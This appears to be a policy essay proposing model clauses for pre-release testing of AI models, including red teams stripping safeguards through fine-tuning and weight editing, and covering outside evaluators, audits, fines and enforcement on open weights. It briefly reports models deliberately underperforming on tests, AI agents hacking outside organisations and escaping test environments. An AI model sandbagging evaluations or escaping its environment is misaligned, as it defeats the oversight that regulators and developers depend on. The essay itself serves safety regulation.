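Rules on engine emissions are more precise. A mechanic can sometimes adjust an engine to run better and pollute more, so regulators have to decide which settings count as adjustable. An older federal rule for small engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement of certification*, does not count a setting as adjustable if the manufacturer has permanently sealed it or if people cannot normally reach it with "ordinary tools". For diesel engines, the California Air Resources Board's *On-Road Heavy-Duty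 and Off-Road Compression Ignition Certification Programs* has the manufacturer submit samples, which the board itself tampers with using screwdrivers, pliers, hammers and anything else the public can buy, online or in shops, at the time of certification.

This is very close to an attack budget. It specifies what a manufacturer's seal must withstand, and it becomes stricter without a new rule when better tools go on sale. An AI standard could likewise include in its attack budget every attack tool that anyone can download on the day a model is released.

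The federal rules also cover settings that remain adjustable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other requirements*, which applies to heavy vehicles, requires a vehicle to meet the emission limits at every point in the "practically adjustable range" and lets the regulator test at any of those points. The manufacturer can therefore make a setting hard to change or ensure that the vehicle meets the limits even when the setting is changed. Similarly, an open-weight developer can build safeguards that withstand tampering or show that the model would stay below the danger threshold even if someone removed them.

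Unlike trucks, model weights can be copied. If it takes two hours to tamper with a truck, tampering with a thousand trucks takes two thousand hours. But once one person has removed a model's safeguards, a thousand others can download the result in minutes. Regulators can therefore write engine rules with an ordinary mechanic in mind, but for weights they have to plan for the most capable person likely to share a modified model. Trucks also wear out, and inspectors can find them on the road, so a test that uses only the tools available on the day of certification works better for trucks than for weights.

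### A sample clause on testing

The clause below borrows the engine rules' precision. Its figures would need evidence that does not yet exist.

> 1. A developer shall test a covered model for each capability in the Schedule before releasing it or giving users its weights, a way to fine-tune it or new tools.
> 2. The developer shall test a version without safeguards, using the tools and number of attempts in the Schedule. If users will be able to change the weights, the developer shall also test a version that it has fine-tuned for the listed capability, spending up to $100,000 on staff, data and computing.
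> 3. The model passes if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below the level in the Schedule.
> 4. A developer shall not release a model that fails unless its safeguards pass the test in the next section.
> 5. A person who modifies a model is its developer only if that person releases it after training it for a listed capability or removing its safeguards.
> 6. The agency shall review the Schedule by July 1 each year.

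For the electricity attack, the Schedule might describe the simulated network and require 200 attempts with a level of 10%. Because the upper limit of the interval is what counts, the model could succeed at most 11 times. Eleven successes give a measured rate of 5.5% with an upper limit just under 10%, and a twelfth would push that limit over 10%. The uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, who could reduce it by running more attempts, which would narrow the interval and let the model pass with a higher measured rate.

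The budget is set in dollars rather than training steps so that the test attacks get stronger as computing gets cheaper. Counting the cost of data towards the budget also credits a developer for filtering its training data, since outsiders would have to pay to replace the missing material. The test should therefore exclude the documents the developer filtered out, unless an outsider could get them within the budget.

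### A sample clause on tamper resistance

> (1) This section applies to a model that fails the test in the previous section. (2) Two teams that did not build the safeguards shall each spend 30 days and up to $100,000 trying to make the model show a listed capability. The developer shall tell them how the safeguards work. (3) If the developer will release the weights, the developer shall give the teams the weights. Between them, the teams shall try further training, editing internal representations, controlling prompts and output, and adding information or tools, separately and together. (4) If the developer will keep the weights, the teams shall have the same access as a customer, including any fine-tuning the developer offers. (5) The teams shall repeat their most successful attack for the number of attempts in the Schedule. The safeguards pass if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval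 for its success rate is below the level in the Schedule. (6) The agency shall review the budget and the list of attacks by July 1 each year, and within 30 days of learning that someone has defeated safeguards that passed.

The clause does not require measuring how much general ability the model keeps after tampering. That measurement is unnecessary because the teams measure success at the dangerous task, and a model wrecked by tampering will fail at that task too.

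The teams repeat their best attack so that the safeguards fail the test if one team is blocked 199 times and then finds a method that works every time.

### The clauses applied to three developers

In the electricity example, the developer's hosted model reached the control systems in 40 of 200 attempts without safeguards. It fails the first clause, so two teams attack the finished product through ordinary accounts. Earlier, red-teamers got past its safeguards once in 200 attempts, and the second clause would require repeating the method that worked. The developer can release the model if the method succeeds in nine of 200 further attempts, but has to fix the flaw and test again if it succeeds in 60. The two teams cost up to $200,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

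If the same developer wants to publish the weights, refusal training will almost certainly not be enough, because the teams can remove it and get back to 40 successes or more. The hypothetical stronger safeguard held the model to eight successes against teams with $20,000 each, but it would need a new test with the larger budget. Suppose instead that a less capable model succeeds twice in 200 attempts without safeguards and seven times after fine-tuning. It passes the first clause, and its developer can publish the weights without any tamper-resistant safeguard.

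The third developer is a firm of ten people that downloads this weaker model and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions about their electricity bills. Neither clause applies to it. If the firm instead trains the model to break into networks, as a product for security testers, it becomes the developer and has to run the first test. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a cost of $46 per attempt for one open-weight model. At that rate, 200 attempts would cost about $9,200 in computing, plus the cost of access to a suitable network. If the firm planned to publish the weights, fine-tuning for the test would add to the cost.

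If the model fails, the second test could cost the firm another $200,000, even if it only wants to sell the product to six electricity companies that will use it to find their own weaknesses. A better version of the draft would let the agency approve a release to a few named defenders after a cheaper test, provided they keep the weights secure.

Neither clause would deter an anonymous hobbyist from removing a model's safeguards and uploading the result, so the original developer has to test the model on the assumption that someone will do this.

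### Whether the science can support a pass mark

Critics of writing minimum standards into law can cite the government's own experts. NIST calls methods for managing misuse risk "nascent" and safeguards often "brittle". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST announces another draft, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Khan argues that even biological and cyber capabilities have no agreed evaluation methods, and that a duty to monitor something nobody can define will not bind anyone.

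This is a good argument against setting a pass mark for every risk at once, but a weaker one against requiring tests. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their models, and developers have little commercial reason to pay for better measurements unless someone demands them. A law could require testing and detailed records from the start, then add a pass mark for each capability once independent laboratories get similar results on the same model. Simulated attacks on networks would probably be ready for a pass mark before tests of biological uplift, because success is easier to verify and testers can repeat the attempt hundreds of times.

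Developers may also train to the test. They want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a model might fail the official questions while keeping the underlying knowledge, as happened with an early version of TAR. Keeping tests secret and varied helps prevent this. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. A regulator could likewise publish a test's type and difficulty but keep the network and questions secret and change them every year. Outside teams could also fine-tune the model to check for hidden knowledge.

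### Whether open-weight developers could comply

Open-weight developers may object that no model could pass a tamper-resistance test. This is probably true today of models that are well above a danger threshold without their safeguards, and the clause would block their release, as intended. Most open-weight models are much less capable than frontier models and could pass the first clause without any special protection. The clause would mainly hurt defenders and researchers who would have used the most capable open models. Legislators should weigh that harm openly and preferably include a provision for gated access.

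Safeguards that anyone can strip out still stop some people who use the official version and never look for another, and they can delay the first good stripped copy. A law could reasonably require basic refusal training for those reasons, though others argue that requiring removable safeguards is pointless. Such safeguards do little against skilled attackers, and the law should not let the developer count refusal training as a reason to publish. The sample clauses give credit only for safeguards that survive the attacks.

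### Free speech

In the United States, publishing model weights may count as speech under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

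Model weights look more like a working device than source code does, since people don't read them to learn an author's ideas. But researchers do study them, and a court might take that into account. A drafter can reduce the risk of a successful free-speech challenge by regulating only what a model can do in a test, leaving developers free to publish papers and code about it, and keeping other forms of access open. A rule that any developer can satisfy by meeting a fixed standard is also likely to be safer than one that requires an official's permission for each publication, because American courts are especially suspicious of licences to publish.

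### Legal protection for testers

A duty to test can put testers in legal danger. Most companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so an outside researcher who tries may lose an account or face a lawsuit. NIST recommends that developers waive such terms for their red teams and publish a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws.

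These promises are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them or interpret "good faith" narrowly after an embarrassing result. A statute could make the safe harbour compulsory and set its conditions. For example, testers might have to use only their own accounts and systems, stop once a flaw is clear and give the developer time to fix it.

No company can waive the criminal law, which matters most for child sexual abuse material, one of the misuses that NIST says developers should manage. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess such images for any purpose, so the most direct test of an image model would be illegal. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce them. An exception like this has to be narrow, because offenders would otherwise claim to be testing. It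 needs named testers, secure premises and prompt destruction of anything the model produces.

Where no exception exists, a law should not require the direct test. Developers can instead search their training data for known illegal images and test whether the model produces lawful sexual content. This evidence is weaker but safe to collect. Biological testing can similarly use harmless stand-ins. NIST advises that a stand-in should be at least as easy as the real task. An attacker who fails at the stand-in is then unlikely to manage the real task, whereas failure at a harder stand-in would prove very little.

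## Checking compliance and enforcing the duties

Suppose the developer in the electricity example reports that its model reached the control systems in 11 of 200 attempts, which just passes the sample clause on testing. The developer might have tried three harnesses, counted 11, 19 and 34 successes, and reported only the first. A regulator who sees only the final report cannot detect this.

### What a checker needs to see

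A dated test plan would expose that choice if it fixed the harness, the number of attempts and the pass mark before the first run. The checker also needs a log of every attempt, including runs the developer abandoned. The log shows whether the model failed at the task, refused it or hit a software fault, and only failure at the task is evidence of safety.

To rerun a test, a checker needs a version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving models, both with and without safeguards, to outside testers in biology and cybersecurity. Some testers could also read the models' reasoning, which can reveal when a model is deliberately underperforming. The checker also needs the developer's harness, which is the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned in October that testing a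 model alone can miss the effect of that software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

To test tamper resistance, a checker needs the full weights, or at least freedom to fine-tune and edit them on the developer's machines. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its fine-tuning study rather than repeat it, because few organisations could run experiments on that scale. Their comments changed the final procedure, but a reviewer who has only the developer's records cannot show that a different attack would have succeeded. If computing power is the obstacle, the developer can supply it and let the checker choose the attacks.

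The last requirement is a record of the release decision that shows who made it, which test results they had seen and who disagreed. Even good tests are of little use if managers approved the release before the results arrived.

SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the closest existing example of an outside check on a company's judgement about misuse. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones.

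### Auditing compliance and judging adequacy

An auditor checks whether a company followed its policy, while an assessor judges whether the policy is good enough. The developer with the 90% biology quiz would pass an audit if it ran the quiz and acted on the score, but an assessor would object that the quiz cannot rule out danger.

Illinois requires only the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, states that the auditor must describe and explain material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The audit could therefore reveal that managers routinely overrule the safety team.

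The auditor's access is less suited to checking tamper resistance. A developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. The auditor cannot run a fine-tuning attack under those conditions. If the developer did not commit to such a test in its framework, the auditor would also struggle to argue that the model weights were necessary.

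METR's work at Anthropic shows what an assessor can add to a compliance audit, although it concerned models acting against their developers' intentions, not misuse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low. They also made two points that a compliance auditor would have had no reason to report: they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to the safeguards, and they doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

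Assessors and developers can also disagree about the main result. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer settles such disagreements, so a law requiring assessments should specify who decides.

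The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The verifier could subcontract specialised work, which would suit tamper tests, but would remain responsible for the result.

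A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, which the threat of losing its licence could help offset. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wants a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Revoking the licence of a verifier whose approved models fail would serve that aim, but it depends on what counts as failure. If only catastrophes counted, a careless verifier could approve ten dangerous models and keep its licence, because catastrophes are rare and published weights may take years to cause one. Failed retests would be a better basis for revocation. A government laboratory could retest a sample of approved models each year and withdraw the licence of any verifier whose results were repeatedly far too favourable.

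### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own understanding.

According to 日本時事新聞, the access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of the models, because METR also works with competitors. Excluding customer data may be necessary for privacy, but it would make one misuse safeguard, account monitoring, hard to check, because the evidence of whether it catches abusers is in customers' traffic.

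Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels:

- At the first, they receive only what a narrow investigation needs and publish with the company's approval.
- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove information in set categories.
- At the third, where METR is so far alone, they have the same publication rights and employee-like access.

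Anthropic decides whether a piece of information falls into one of the categories, which can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

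OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

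Critics had expected more, because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

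The interview rules also limit what the assessors can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers Goodfire's part close to contract work, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

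The main limitation for the misuse duties is the subject matter. OpenAI's four assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice bad behaviour. At Anthropic, METR's published reviews have covered misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological chapter with less access. Neither company has announced an embedded evaluator to strip the safeguards from a model and measure what remains.

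### Who chooses, pays, publishes and redacts

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who publishes | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers at OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment; some testers decline it | Testers, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | METR takes no payment but uses free computing | METR, with no veto | Anthropic, within set categories |
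| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI may request redactions |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Developer, within 30 days | Developer |

(Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is the source for METR's funding.)

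Reviewers' rights to publish their findings have improved quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. The newer agreement contains no veto. In every case, the developer still chooses who does the checking. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to choose a licensed organisation.

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money. Since neither exists, 日本時事新聞 reports, it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work. Illinois will charge large developers a share of its administrative costs. It could solve the problem by collecting auditors' fees the same way and assigning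 the auditors itself.

Some redaction is unavoidable, since a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. Redaction does less damage when the checker can say how the cuts affected the conclusions and when someone outside management sees the whole report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Illinois's approach is weaker because the developer keeps the unredacted audit and sends the state a redacted copy. The state should receive the full version in confidence.

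### Fines and orders

California can fine a developer up to $1 million. New York and Illinois will be able to fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, the penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements or breaches its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

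Whether a fine deters violations depends on the chance of getting caught. If a developer gains $5 million by skipping a test and has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $25 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. That is far above any of the state limits. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the fine for one violation could reach $25 million in 25 days.

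The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters most for open-weight developers with little revenue. For a developer with €100 million in turnover, 3% is €3 million, but the maximum fine is still €15 million.

An order can stop a danger, whereas a fine can only punish the developer for it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. These limits are a reasonable protection against political misuse. But the bill's summary describes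 no milder order for cases where a developer's safeguards are inadequate but the danger isn't imminent.

Europe has that intermediate step. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, impose fines and require a provider to withdraw a model, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office's resources are modest, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

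### Enforcement so far

The best-documented enforcement steps are European. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which it needs. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post about OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face.

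In October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices.

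Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to go beyond information requests to evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary. The signatories note that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, an office that receives the report of 11 successes in 200 attempts cannot check whether it is accurate.

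### Sanctions once the weights are public

All these sanctions work better on a hosted model.

| Sanction | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Punishes the breach and may deter others | The same, but copies keep working |
| Correction order | The developer can add a filter or retrain the model for every user | The developer can publish a corrected version, which users can ignore |
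| Emergency suspension | Access ends for everyone | The developer's own service and downloads end |
| Withdrawal from the EU market | Lawful access ends in the EU | Official copies and compliant businesses disappear; private copies remain |

Enforcement has to come before publication. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for a referral to the Secretary, and in one month GLM-5.3 averaged about 41,000 downloads every three days. If a developer published a comparable model just after its verifier found an imminent risk, people could download it tens of thousands of times before the Secretary received the referral. The law should forbid publication from when the verifier tells the developer of its finding until the Secretary has decided.

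If a model would exceed a danger threshold without its safeguards, the developer should have to give the regulator the test results 30 days before publishing the weights. This would give the regulator time to read the logs and repeat the most important attack. Requiring this for every model would delay harmless ones for little benefit.

### Developers abroad

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so rules that bind only American and European companies would miss many of the releases that matter most. The AI Act does cover foreign providers that offer their models in the EU, and the FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". But fines are harder to collect from a company with no staff or assets in the country, and a foreign developer that only uploads a file has little to lose there.

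*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes enforcing safety rules through the companies that distribute and run the models. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on models that fail a safety assessment could apply to hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He would also require every developer, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules before gaining access to the US market.

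The usual objection to a US ban, which MacCarthy quotes from the writer Tony Peng, is that weights are "shared globally in minutes" once published, so a ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while criminals downloaded the model elsewhere. MacCarthy answers that opponents of gun control make the same argument, and that governments also ban child abuse images though some people still obtain them. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to look for them.

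MacCarthy is right that an imperfect ban can be useful, but he overstates how much attackers depend on the companies it would reach. Anyone who has downloaded a model can pass it on, and attackers with suitable hardware can run it themselves. Orders to hosting sites would mainly stop people with little skill or persistence. Orders to cloud companies could hinder attackers who want to run many copies at once, since they would need to rent chips. But to comply, a cloud company would have to find out what its customers run, which would seriously intrude on their privacy.

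The comparison with child abuse images is also imperfect, because those images have no legitimate use, while open-weight models help defenders, as one did at Hugging Face in July. A government that bans a model should therefore let named defenders keep using it, even though criminals may already have copies.

Market access gives governments more leverage over companies that sell something. Z.AI charges for a hosted service, so losing American customers would hurt it. The condition could also bar American businesses from building products on a model whose developer had not passed the tests. This would increase the pressure because many US start-ups use Chinese open-weight models, but much of the burden would fall on those start-ups. A developer that released weights purely for prestige would face little pressure.

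### Prospects for agreement between states

Talks on AI safety between the United States and China were due to begin in September 2026. MacCarthy thinks the two countries can cooperate if the work stays narrow and technical, and notes that they already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. The EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects progress to take time.

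A broad pact looks unlikely soon. A narrow agreement on testing models before their weights are released is more likely, partly because anyone who downloads the weights could use them to attack either country. Each government could also check much of the other's compliance without sending inspectors, by repeating the agreed tests on the published weights.

Such a check would reveal a violation only after the release could no longer be undone. An agreement would therefore need a step before publication, such as advance notice and a delay for models above an agreed level of capability. Z.AI's voluntary two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is a small precedent. The hardest part to negotiate would be what happens if the tests go badly during the delay, because one government would then be asking another to stop a company that the other regards as a national success.
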